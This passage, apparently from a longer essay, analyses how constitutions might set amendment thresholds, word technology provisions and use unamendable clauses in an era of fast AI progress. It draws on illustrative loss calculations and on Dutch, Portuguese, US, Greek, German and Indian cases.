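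A separate, stricter rule for changing the threshold also helps. A constitution that requires a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing that rule is always self-stable, but the more familiar combination of a simple majority and a two-thirds majority may not be. In Barbera and Jackson's example, 11 of 16 voters almost always favour change and the other five almost never do. The 11 would like to cut the requirement for ordinary decisions from nine votes to six, and they have enough votes for a two-thirds majority. A two-thirds rule protects the ordinary threshold only while about a third of voters are unwilling to lower it and about a third are unwilling to raise it. If a technological shock made most people much keener on rapid change, that protection could disappear.

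Every voter in this model has one equal vote. Gafni (2025) drops that restriction in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, so the group can also vote to give some members more power than others. He assumes that each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose any future motion, and that a voter who would do equally well under two rules may vote for either. He considers rules under which extra support never hurts a motion and unanimous votes prevail, and proves that, of these, only a dictatorship can survive.

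The process can start, for example, with five people who decide by simple majority. Someone proposes a new rule that would let voter 3 pass a motion with the support of either voter 1 or voter 2. Voter 3 gains from this rule. Voter 1 is as likely to gain by siding with voter 3 as to lose when voters 2 and 3 outvote her, so she is indifferent, and voter 2 is indifferent for the same reason. If both vote for the proposal, it passes with three votes, although voters 4 and 5 lose by it.

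The result depends heavily on how indifferent people vote. If they always keep the existing rule, more rules survive. Gafni then finds three kinds that would hold whatever beliefs the voters share about future decisions: dictatorship, majority voting among three people, and arrangements in which one person has a veto but needs a partner to pass anything. If a rule only has to hold under some shared belief, every weighted majority rule qualifies. In computer searches with groups of four and five, voters who considered what a change would lead to kept some rules that short-sighted voters would have abandoned, and some of those rules served the group better.

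Gafni finds that requiring unanimity to change the voting rule can protect simple majority rule if the number of voters is odd and indifferent voters choose to keep the current rule. He is sceptical that separate amendment rules work in practice, because whoever wins ordinary votes can make decisions about budgets, appointments and emergencies, and may use those decisions to make the amendment rule ineffective.

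### A small change that shifts power

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, study what happens when a reform changes who can make the next one. In one example, the elite ruling an absolute monarchy would be better off in a constitutional monarchy, because a more secure middle class would invest more. But that change would also give the middle class enough power to introduce democracy, which the elite likes least.

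Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite receives 5 a year under absolutism, 7 under constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy. If the elite adopts constitutional monarchy and the middle class then takes a year to bring in democracy, the elite receives 7 in the first year and 2 in each of the next nine. That totals 25 over ten years, compared with 50 under absolutism. An elite that looks only one year ahead will reform, but a patient one will refuse, even though it would be better off in the first year.

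The same mechanism can work against democracy. An amendment that gave the executive sole control of the state's AI systems might look administrative, and legislators who would never vote to abolish elections might support it. If that control then made later amendments easier to force through, they would have given up more power than they intended. This is a reason to give provisions that decide who holds power stronger protection than their immediate effects would justify. The drawback is that legislators who fear what an amendment could lead to may also reject one that would have done good.

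### Adding up the two errors

A simple calculation can bring together the two pressures that AI puts on a constitution, which are provisions that go out of date quickly and protections that are hard to win back. For a given threshold,

yearly loss = λ(1 − a)D + μbH

The first term is the expected loss from a constitution that is too rigid, where λ is the yearly chance that it needs a correction, a is the chance that the correction passes, and D is the loss if the correction fails. The second term is the expected loss from a constitution that is too loose, where μ is the yearly chance that someone attempts capture through an amendment, b is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and H is the loss if it does.

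All the numbers that follow are invented. Let μ be 0.02, or one attempt every 50 years on average. Let D be 1 and H be 20, so that capture is 20 times as bad as a missed correction. A higher threshold lowers both a and b:

| Threshold | a | b | Loss if λ = 0.02 | Loss if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.122 | 0.140 |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Three quarters | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.168 |

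For example, with a two-thirds rule and λ = 0.2, the yearly loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.100 from missed corrections and 0.02 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.020 from capture.

Three quarters is the best of these thresholds if the constitution needs a correction once in 50 years, and two thirds is best if it needs one every five years. The best threshold switches from three quarters to two thirds at one correction every 25 years, and a simple majority becomes best when corrections are needed more often than every four years. Faster technological change is therefore a reason to lower the threshold, as long as b stays the same.

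An AI advantage could also raise b by helping whoever holds it win or coerce the votes an amendment needs. Suppose b rises to 0.5 at one half, 0.3 at two thirds and 0.25 at three quarters. With λ = 0.2, the losses become 0.22, 0.22 and 0.26. Two thirds no longer does better than a simple majority. It now lets through as many capture attempts as a simple majority did before b rose. It still blocks more of them than a simple majority does now, but it also blocks more corrections, which cancels out the benefit.

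A high threshold can still be the best choice when AI makes capture easier. With λ = 0.02 and the higher values of b, the losses are 0.202, 0.130 and 0.116, so three quarters is still best, although its loss is almost five times what it was. In that case the drafter should keep the high threshold and look for other ways to reduce b.

The values of a and b depend on who sits in the legislature as well as on the threshold. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo, 2026) simulated a parliament of 1,000 members with two parties and some independents chosen by lot. It measured efficiency by combining how many proposals pass with how much they benefit society. Higher thresholds reduced the number of proposals that passed. When the parties were close in size, only simple majority kept the parliament efficient. When one party dominated,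 a higher threshold could improve the result.

Their formula gives the number of independents at which the larger party can no longer pass proposals alone. If that party holds 70% of the seats not held by independents, the number is 285 under simple majority and 47 under a two-thirds rule. An election can therefore make a threshold that was a strong check into a weak one.

### When a loss cannot be undone

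The calculation treats H as a fixed amount, but much of the harm in capture comes from its permanence. If a bad amendment does 1 unit of harm a year and the next parliament repeals it after four years, the total harm is 4 units. If nobody can ever repeal it, the harm continues indefinitely. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

Suppose a legislature is considering whether to repeal a protection against the use of AI in policing. There is an even chance that the protection will prove pointless, in which case repeal brings a gain of 10. Otherwise it will prove vital, and repeal will bring a permanent loss of 8. Repealing now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, so it is better than never repealing. But suppose that waiting a few years would reveal which case is true, and would reduce the gain from a correct repeal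 to 8. The expected value of waiting is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, so an amendment rule that delays repeal would benefit the country in this case.

The same numbers can be an argument against entrenchment. Suppose the legislature is instead deciding whether to entrench a new rule on AI that no later parliament could realistically remove. The rule is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or to lock in a mistake with a loss of 8. Entrenching it now is again worth 1, and waiting is again worth 4. Option value favours the choice that is easier to reverse, and entrenchment can be as hard to reverse as repeal.

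Waiting is also worth less if the chance to act may disappear. In the second example, suppose there is a probability q that someone seizes power during the delay and prevents the legislature from adopting the rule. If failing to adopt it counts as zero, waiting is worth 4(1 − q), and entrenching now is better once q exceeds 75%. If the two options were closer in value, a much lower risk would be enough to favor entrenching now.

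Option value usually favours entrenching provisions that keep later choices open, such as free elections, independent courts and limits on terms of office. Entrenching a detailed rule about how a particular AI system may work closes off choices that a later parliament may need. Many clauses do some of both. For example, a requirement that a human officer approve every use of force preserves a check on power, but it also fixes a method that may stop working.

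### The record of forecasting AI

A drafter who could predict how often AI would make a provision obsolete could estimate λ and choose a threshold to match, but recent forecasts give little reason for confidence in such predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

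Todd includes his own forecasting mistakes. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

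The largest error concerned mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a million-dollar award for solving a famous problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%.

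Forecasters did better on some other questions. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Even forecasts of AI's abilities have been fairly good over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, against an actual score of 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on the cybersecurity test Cybench.

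These forecasts looked only a year or two ahead, while a constitution may last for decades. They also concerned test scores, which are easier to define than the date a legal provision stops working. Todd thinks many of his early forecasts were too slow because he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last. A drafter today faces the same difficulty and could instead overestimate the pace of change.

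In the two-error calculation with the original values of b, a drafter who expects λ to be 0.02 will choose three quarters. If λ turns out to be 0.2, the yearly loss is 0.168, which is 0.048 more than with two thirds. A drafter who makes the opposite mistake, choosing two thirds when λ is really 0.02, loses 0.006 more per year than with three quarters. With these numbers, underestimating the pace of change adds eight times as much loss as overestimating it.

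Suppose the drafter thinks two futures are equally likely. In the slow one, λ is 0.02 and b keeps its original values. In the fast one, λ is 0.2 and AI raises b as described above. The average losses are 0.171 for a threshold of one half, 0.125 for two thirds and 0.142 for three quarters. Two thirds has the lowest average loss, although it is not the single best threshold in either future. Other invented numbers would give other answers, but the example shows why a drafter should compare thresholds across several futures rather than only in the one that seems most likely.

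People may also agree on a threshold because they disagree about the future. Nakada and colleagues describe two groups voting on whether to require a two-thirds majority for an amendment. One group wants the amendment and believes that more than two thirds of voters do too. The other opposes it and is equally sure that enough voters agree to block it. Both vote for the rule because they expect to win under it. They cannot both be right, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rule is good.

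### Actors who change the odds

The two-error calculation treats a, b and μ as fixed once the drafter has chosen a threshold, but the people the threshold is meant to restrain can change all three. They can replace hostile legislators, alter the electoral system or pressure those whose votes they lack, and they may try more often when their chances improve. If μ doubles to 0.04 in the case where λ is 0.2 and AI has raised b, the losses become 0.42 for one half, 0.34 for two thirds and 0.36 for three quarters. The higher thresholds are again better than a simple majority, but all three losses are much larger than before.

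An actor that benefits from a flaw in the constitution can lower a instead. Suppose it gains firm control of 34 seats in a parliament of 100. No correction it opposes can then reach two thirds or three quarters, so a falls to zero at both thresholds. With λ = 0.2 and the original values of b, the losses become 0.220 for two thirds and 0.208 for three quarters. A simple majority still gives 0.140, which is now the lowest loss of the three.

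## Should a provision name the technology or state a general principle?

The two-error calculation used a fixed λ, the yearly chance that a constitution needs a correction, but drafters can lower λ through their choice of words. Technology-specific drafting names a device or technique, while technology-neutral drafting states only the interest the clause protects. Protecting private messages rather than telegrams, for example, avoids the need for an amendment once people send emails.

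Cutting λ from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the yearly loss from 0.120 to 0.030, given a two-thirds threshold and the original values of a and b. No change of threshold lowers the loss as much in that example. But someone then has to decide how the neutral wording applies to each new device, and may decide late or badly. Neutral wording is better here only if such mistakes add less than 0.090 to the yearly loss.

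### Twenty-five years to replace the telegraph

Article 13 of the Dutch constitution used to protect the secrecy of letters, telephone calls and telegrams. The constitution had protected letters since the 19th century but added telephone calls and telegrams only in 1983, when the government argued that the telephone and telegraph had gained an important place in society. Officials needed a judge's permission to open a letter, but a minister's permission was enough for a call or a telegram. By 2014 almost nobody used the telegraph, and lawyers could apply the article to newer media only by stretching its wording, as the government explained in its *Memorie van toelichting* (Tweede Kamer, 2014).

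The first bill to modernise the article, in the Tweede Kamer's *Voorstel van wet* (1997), dates from 5 July 1997. That November the government switched from a list of techniques to a general right to confidential communication, in the Tweede Kamer's *Nota van wijziging* (1997). Some members preferred to keep the list. Te Veldhuis (1998), in *Tweede nader gewijzigd amendement van het lid Te Veldhuis c.s*, proposed adding "comparable" techniques to the list and protecting data about a communication as well as its content.

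The lower house passed the bill in January 1998, but the Senate objected that the public had had no chance to debate it and that no expert commission had prepared it. The government put the bill on hold and promised a commission (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 1998). It withdrew the bill in 1999.

Members of the Dutch parliament asked the cabinet whether it might not know what to put in the constitution. The cabinet replied, in the Tweede Kamer's *Grondrechten in het digitale tijdperk* (2001), that rights should be written in technology-neutral terms precisely because technology is unpredictable. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, criticised the drafts that followed. A new commission recommended neutral wording again in 2010, and the government introduced another bill in 2014.

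That bill completed its first reading in August 2017. The Dutch amendment rule then requires an election to the lower house and a second vote, with a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The last election had been in March 2017, so the next regular one was due in 2021. NL Times' *Right to a fair trial to be added to Dutch constitution* (2022) reported that the lower house approved the bill in April 2022. The final law, Staatsblad's *Wet van 6 juli 2022* (2022), came 25 years and a day after the first bill.

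The required election and second vote account for only about five of those years. Politicians spent most of the rest disagreeing about what a neutral text should cover. Other law filled part of the gap, which limited the damage from the delay. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the European Convention's right to respect for correspondence covers email. A country without such a treaty would have had to rely on ordinary laws.

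### What the neutral wording still takes for granted

The new Article 13 gives everyone a right to respect for "the privacy of his correspondence and telecommunications", in the English text of FRA's *Constitution of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*. The state may restrict the right only in cases laid down by law and with a judge's authorisation. For national security, the law may let someone else authorise the restriction.

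The Dutch government wanted "telecommunications" to mean any transfer of information over a distance without a person or object physically travelling. Ordinary telecommunications law covers only electronic means, but the Tweede Kamer memorandum gives the constitutional term a wider meaning in case someone invents a non-electronic method. The memorandum also counts exchanges with a machine as communication if the machine stands in for a person or an institution.

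Even so, the article assumes that every message has a sender, a recipient and a third party that carries or stores it. It protects a draft email on a provider's server, because the provider holds it, but not the same draft on the writer's own hard drive. A conversation with an AI chatbot fits this pattern badly. The internet provider that carries the user's words is clearly a third party, but the AI company that stores them may count as the recipient. Article 13 might then not protect the conversation when the police ask the company for it, and the user would have to rely on the general right to privacy in Article 10.

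The article also covers only the content of a message. Data about when, for how long and with whom someone communicated fall under Article 10, which does not require a judge's authorisation. Bits of Freedom (2012), a Dutch digital rights group, had asked the government to include such data. Their exclusion does more harm when software can infer a person's friends, habits and beliefs from these records.

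Treating all media alike weakened the protection of letters. The old article required a judge's permission to open a letter, even when national security was at stake. The new article drops that requirement in national security cases, though Parliament can keep it in ordinary law.

### Clauses that name the computer

Portugal chose specific wording in 1976, two years after the end of its dictatorship. Article 35 of its new constitution gave citizens the right to see the information about them in "mechanographic" records, a term from the age of punched cards. It barred the use of computers to process data on political beliefs, religious faith or private life, except for anonymous statistics. It also prohibited giving each citizen a single national number.

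The article's 1976 ban on processing data about private life by computer, if read literally, could have stopped a hospital from computerising its patients' records. Parliament revised the article in 1982, 1989 and 1997. The last revision allowed computers to process sensitive data with a person's consent or under a law with safeguards against discrimination. It also extended the same protection to paper files.

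Portugal's ban on a single number for each person is still in force, but technology has weakened it. It was meant to stop the state from combining all its files on a person, and in 1976 the practical way to combine them was through a shared number. Software can now match records by name, date of birth, address or face. A government could therefore obey the ban and still build the combined file that the drafters feared.

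Missouri and Michigan added electronic data to older clauses against unreasonable searches. In August 2014 about three quarters of Missouri voters approved the addition of "electronic communications and data" to a list that already included persons, papers and homes. In November 2020 almost nine in ten Michigan voters approved a similar change. The amendments establish that a file can have the same protection as a sheet of paper, but they leave open what counts as a search, what makes one unreasonable, and whether data on a company's server still belong to the user.

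Technology-specific wording is most dangerous in constitutions that are hard to amend, such as that of the United States. Portugal could fix Article 35 three times in 21 years because two thirds of the members of its single chamber can revise the constitution, normally once every five years. The Netherlands, by contrast, needed 25 years to replace one list.

### How judges updated the Fourth Amendment

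The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Its text has stayed the same, but the Supreme Court has changed what it requires, which makes it a leading example of informal amendment.

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court held that tapping telephone wires was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because the police had not entered the suspects' property. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the amendment protected privacy whatever means the government used to invade it. The Court accepted his view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case in which FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. Since then, a search has included any intrusion on a "reasonable expectation of privacy".

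The correction took 39 years. Congress had restricted wiretapping much sooner, in 1934, but only by an ordinary statute.

Interpretation can also shrink a right. In the 1970s the Court ruled that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in bank records or dialled phone numbers, because they have shared them with a company. This "third-party doctrine" removed more and more from the amendment's reach as people moved their letters, photographs and diaries onto company servers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the doctrine to a week of location records from a mobile carrier.

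The next ruling on location data was the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, on 29 June 2026. After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to supply data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the robbery. Google first sent anonymous data on 19 users, then more detailed data on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Six of the nine justices held that obtaining his location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours.

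Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020 alone. In July 2025 it moved the location data onto users' devices, which it told the Court left it unable to answer such warrants. The justices therefore ruled ten years after police began using the technique, and almost a year after it stopped working against the company that received most of the warrants. They left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. The ruling still matters for other apps that collect locations, but NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether police can draft a lawful geofence warrant.

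Judges gained a great deal of discretion in the process. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in Chatrie's case but urged the Court to abandon the *Katz* test. He complained that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to expect, and that judges are badly placed to determine either. He would have asked whether the location record was one of Chatrie's "papers or effects" and whether the government had searched it. Wording like Missouri's would make the first question easier, though judges would still have to decide whose data it was.

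Only five justices, the smallest possible majority, joined the Supreme Court opinion that relied on *Katz*. Repealing the Fourth Amendment would require the consent of 38 states, but five justices could narrow it in a single case. A technology-neutral clause is therefore only as well entrenched as the court that interprets it, and a government that fills the court with its supporters can weaken the clause without amending it. Where courts cannot strike down laws, the legislature decides how to interpret the clause instead. The Dutch constitution, for example, has long barred judges from reviewing whether acts of parliament are constitutional.

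### Greece's general clause on AI

Naming a technology does not make a clause precise, and leaving it out does not make a clause vague. These provisions cover all four combinations:

| | Precise command | General command |
|---|---|---|
| Names a technology | Portugal, 1976: computers may not process data on political beliefs | Greece, proposed Article 5B: AI must serve freedom and social well-being |
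| Names no device | Netherlands, 2022: reading private messages requires a judge's authorisation, except for national security | United States, 1791: no unreasonable searches |

The Greek clause is weak because it depends on the meaning of "artificial intelligence", a label that engineers have applied to very different systems over the decades, and because it tells officials little about what they may not do. Greek courts can refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the constitution, so a judge could in principle enforce Article 5B. But the judge would have to decide whether, for instance, a system for predicting crime serves the well-being of society, and the government would answer that safety is part of well-being. A government could also use the clause to restrict AI tools that journalists or opposition parties use, by claiming that the tools endanger society.

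Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in To Vima that a vague mention of AI would be only symbolic. He wants the constitution to let citizens challenge decisions that AI has influenced, keep humans legally responsible for those decisions, and require independent audits of the systems the state uses. These requirements would be specific enough for a judge to enforce.

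Most constitutional provisions on AI would work without the word "AI". A constitution could give anyone affected by an official decision the right to know the reasons for it and who is responsible, and to challenge it before a person with the power to reverse it. That would cover decisions made by a clerk, with a spreadsheet, or by a system that hasn't been invented yet. The provision could still fail if the responsible official approved thousands of automated decisions a day without being able to examine them.

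### California's proposed ban on AI lawmaking

In December 2026 Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, proposed a much narrower clause. It would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in state lawmaking, and would invalidate any law made in breach. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis. The amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both houses and then voter approval. NPR (2026) reports that Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human judgment. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule has to be precise about what technology it covers and who may not use it.

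Courts would presumably have to enforce the clause by invalidating laws that violate it, but its effect depends on whether a human legislator's final vote is enough to satisfy it. If a vote is enough, the clause would forbid almost nothing, even in a legislature where AI systems wrote every bill and advised every member how to vote. If it is not, judges would have to decide how much a legislator must read, understand or write for herself. Staff and lobbyists already draft many bills that legislators adopt with few changes, so courts might demand more independent thought about a chatbot's text than about a lobbyist's.

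The clause could also do harm. As more offices use AI for drafting, opponents of almost any new law could ask a court to strike it down. A company facing strict AI regulation could search the legislature's records for signs that a chatbot had helped write the rules. A court friendly to the government could accept such challenges to some laws and reject them for others.

A duty to disclose who or what drafted each bill would be easier to check, and would apply equally to lobbyists, staff and AI systems. It would let voters see when legislators had relied on a machine, but would not stop legislators from delegating their judgment to one.

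### Arguments against neutrality

Chris Reed, a British scholar of technology law, argued in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007) that lawmakers often praise technology neutrality without defining it. A rule that ignores technology altogether differs from one that covers a technology but favours no particular version of it. Murder is a crime whatever the weapon, so the law against it can ignore technology. A rule on electronic signatures has to take technology into account, because it must specify what a signature has to prove, and some techniques prove it better than others.

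Brad Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), which deals mainly with US copyright law, objects that neutral laws cover future inventions, so lawmakers decide how to treat a device before they know what it does. The Dutch article supports this objection, because its neutral wording applies a model of sender, carrier and recipient to chatbots, which its drafters did not have in mind.

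Specific wording also has a democratic advantage. When a legislature has to amend a clause to cover a new device, its members must debate and vote on the change in public, whereas a court's decision to extend a technology-neutral clause depends on which case happens to reach it. But a legislature can avoid the debate for decades, leaving people unprotected in the meantime.

*Should ICT Regulation be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), by the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, recommends wording that is abstract enough to last but concrete enough for people to know what the law requires. These aims conflict within a single sentence, but lawmakers can state the principle in the constitution and put the technical detail in statutes.

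### A lasting principle with definitions that change

Article 10 of the Dutch constitution states a general right to privacy and instructs parliament to make rules on the recording and use of personal data. When an industry group asked for a separate clause on the integrity of information technology, the cabinet replied in the Tweede Kamer papers of 2001 that Article 10's broad instruction was better than a clause naming the technology. Parliament can update the rules by ordinary law while the principle stays entrenched.

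Such an instruction may have little force. In the same papers, the cabinet described a proposed duty to legislate on confidential communication between citizens. The duty would have created no right that a citizen could enforce directly, and it set no minimum level of protection, so a parliament could have complied by passing a very weak law.

Definitions in ordinary law are also easier to capture than the constitution. Suppose two thirds of parliament must agree to repeal a protection against automated surveillance, but a simple majority can define "surveillance". A government with 51 of 100 seats can exclude its newest system from the definition. In the two-error calculation, b would be close to its value for a simple majority, however high the threshold for formal amendment is.

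Drafters can reduce this risk by letting courts apply the principle directly whenever the statute is missing, out of date or too narrow. The constitution could also allow a simple majority to add systems to the list but require a larger majority to remove them. This protects people against a government that wants to narrow the definition, but makes a mistaken addition harder to correct. Courts would have less discretion than under a principle alone, because they would normally start from parliament's list.

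Someone also has to keep the list current. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need changing. A constitution could place a similar duty on its own legislature.

The earlier rule on autonomous weapons could take the same form. The constitution would require that a person who can be held responsible is always able to prevent an unlawful use of force. A statute would require an officer to approve each strike where there is time, and where there is not, it would limit the place, duration and type of target. If faster weapons made individual approval meaningless, parliament could tighten those limits without amending the constitution, and a court could intervene if parliament did nothing.

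## What do unamendable clauses protect, and what do they cost?

Drafters who have separated a lasting principle from its changing details can also put the principle beyond amendment. An unamendable clause, or eternity clause, rules out any amendment on a subject, even one that every legislator and voter supports. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, finds such clauses in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988 and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013.

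Brazil's constitution makes federalism unamendable, Portugal's protects political pluralism in the same way, and Turkey's protects even the national flag (Albert 2023, *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution*). John Locke's constitution for the colony of Carolina declared its whole text unalterable forever, but the colony's owners issued several revised versions within thirty years.

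### Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law

The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. It forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 begins "Human dignity shall be inviolable" (English text from Legislationline) and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state whose government must obey the law. Articles 2 to 19, which contain most of the basic rights, are not listed, so parliament can amend them if it leaves the principles of Articles 1 and 20 intact.

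The 65 people who wrote Germany's Basic Law had seen a two-thirds rule fail. The previous constitution, of 1919, required a two-thirds vote for amendments but set no limit on their content. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The government had already arrested or driven out the Communist members, and armed Nazis stood in the hall. Kommers (2000) writes in *The Basic Law* that the drafters worked "in the shadow of the Third Reich". An unamendable clause could not have stopped the armed men, but it could have deprived the Act of the appearance of legality that made it easier for judges and civil servants to keep serving the regime.

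Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can declare an amendment void under Article 79(3), but it has never done so. It came close over a 1998 amendment to Article 13, which protects the home. The amendment let police bug the homes of people suspected of very serious crimes, normally with a warrant from three judges. The majority in *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) held that human dignity includes a core of private life that the state may never enter, however serious the crime. But it upheld the amendment, because it read the new text, together with the rest of the constitution, as allowing only surveillance laws that respect this core. It then found parts of the surveillance law itself unconstitutional and gave parliament until June 2005 to fix them. If the police unexpectedly record something from the core, they must stop listening and delete it.

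Two of the eight judges would have struck down the amendment itself. They argued that nobody can tell whether a conversation is intimate without listening to it, so the police would always intrude before knowing they had to stop. They also objected to upholding an amendment by adding limits that parliament had left out. If judges can always do that, they wrote, Article 79(3) will not prevent the gradual dismantling of the principles it protects. They warned that people had grown used to the idea that the state may use any surveillance technology once it exists.

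The majority's approach lets parliament respond to new technology while still protecting people from its worst uses. But that protection depends on judges reviewing each law and on police obeying limits that are not in the amended text. Software can now listen to every conversation in a home and pass on only the parts about crime. A court following the 2004 ruling would have to decide whether the intrusion on the core of private life begins when the software listens or only when an officer hears the recording.

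The court has also used the clause to limit what Germany's politicians can do without asking the people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), a summary of its ruling on that treaty, derives the right to vote from human dignity and rules out weighing democracy against other interests. Under the ruling, Germany could join a European federal state only by adopting a new constitution, because the people never authorised their representatives to give up the principles in Article 79(3).

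Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reads the list of unamendable principles in Article 79(3) narrowly. In 2017 parliament amended the constitution to deny public funding to parties that aim to abolish the democratic order, and in 2024 the court applied the new rule to Die Heimat, a small far-right party. According to the court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), the list is exhaustive, and the principle of democracy guarantees equal opportunities only to parties that respect democracy's basic principles. This narrow reading leaves most decisions to elected politicians, but it also lets them write rules against their opponents, with the court as the main safeguard against misuse.

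### India's basic structure doctrine

Judges can also create unamendable principles when the text contains none. India's Parliament can amend most provisions of the constitution if, in each house, two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members approve. In 1970 Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged land reform laws that threatened the monastery's property. While the case was pending, Parliament amended the constitution to confirm that it could amend any part, including fundamental rights.

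On 24 April 1973, seven of the 13 judges held that Parliament may amend any provision of the constitution but may not alter its "basic structure". The judges in the majority differed on what this includes. Chief Justice Sikri listed the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism. Within days the government passed over three judges from the majority and made one of the dissenters chief justice.

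The Supreme Court soon had to apply the doctrine to an incumbent's attempt to protect herself. In June 1975 a court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament for campaign offences. Parliament, with many opposition members in jail, then amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that clause in November, although it upheld her election on other grounds. In 1976 Parliament declared that its amending power had no limits, and in 1980 the court struck that down too.

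Because judges decide what belongs to the basic structure, they can also use the doctrine to protect their own power. In 2015 India's Supreme Court struck down an amendment that Parliament had passed almost without opposition and that gave politicians a role in choosing judges. People still disagree about whether the court was defending judicial independence or its own control over appointments.

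Colombia's constitutional court has a similar doctrine, under which Congress may amend the constitution but not replace it. In 2010 the court relied partly on this doctrine to stop a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office.

### Can an amendment destroy the constitution?

Roznai's theory would justify both kinds of limit. He distinguishes the people's power to create a constitution from the power to amend it, which they delegate to a legislature or another body. He compares the amending body to a trustee, who must follow the terms of the trust and whose power to manage the property does not include a power to destroy it.

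The theory also explains why an old clause can override a newer amendment. A later law normally overrides an earlier one only if both have the same rank. The founders' clause ranks higher because it comes from the people, whereas the amendment comes from their agent, so the clause prevails just as a constitution prevails over an ordinary law. Roznai concludes that an amending body may not abolish a constitution's basic principles, even if the text doesn't forbid it, because the result would be a different constitution under the old name.

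Delegation alone does not prove this, since a principal can give an agent very wide powers, as the Spanish and Austrian constitutions do by allowing total revision. The founders were also often far from being "the people". State parliaments chose the drafters of Germany's Basic Law during the Allied occupation, and Germans never voted on it in a national referendum. Contiades and Fotiadou (2019), in *Constitutional Resilience and Unamendability*, warn against comparing an idealised founding with the ordinary politics of amendment. The trustee comparison is more persuasive as a reason to distrust incumbents who rewrite the rules of their own office than as an account of what founders agreed.

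Roznai argues that only the people can bind the amending body, so that body can later remove anything it adds, including a clause it declares unamendable. He applies this even to the 1861 proposal to entrench American slavery permanently. The next Greek Parliament could try to add the proposed AI clause to the constitution's list of unamendable provisions in Article 110, but on his theory a later Parliament could take it off the list by the normal amendment procedure. If he is right, a country with an existing constitution could make a protection against AI-enabled abuse permanent only by adopting a new constitution or by persuading judges that the protection follows from a principle the founders already made unamendable.

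### The handcuffs objection

Albert calls unamendable rules "constitutional handcuffs". He accepts that every constitution restrains its citizens, and that majorities have supported terrible things, such as racial segregation in the United States. But he objects that unamendable clauses, unlike ordinary amendment rules, bind later generations to rules they never accepted and cannot change even by a unanimous vote. He would instead use very demanding amendment procedures that citizens could eventually satisfy.

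Roznai replies that an unamendable clause blocks only amendment, because the people can still adopt a new constitution. But replacing the constitution to correct one sentence would open everything else in it to renegotiation, including protections that nobody had planned to change, and a country in crisis might lose more than it gained.

A better reply is that some permanent rules have option value. A permanent ban on abolishing elections keeps later choices open, so Albert's objection is much weaker against it than against a permanent economic policy or flag.

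### Do permanent clauses help in a crisis?

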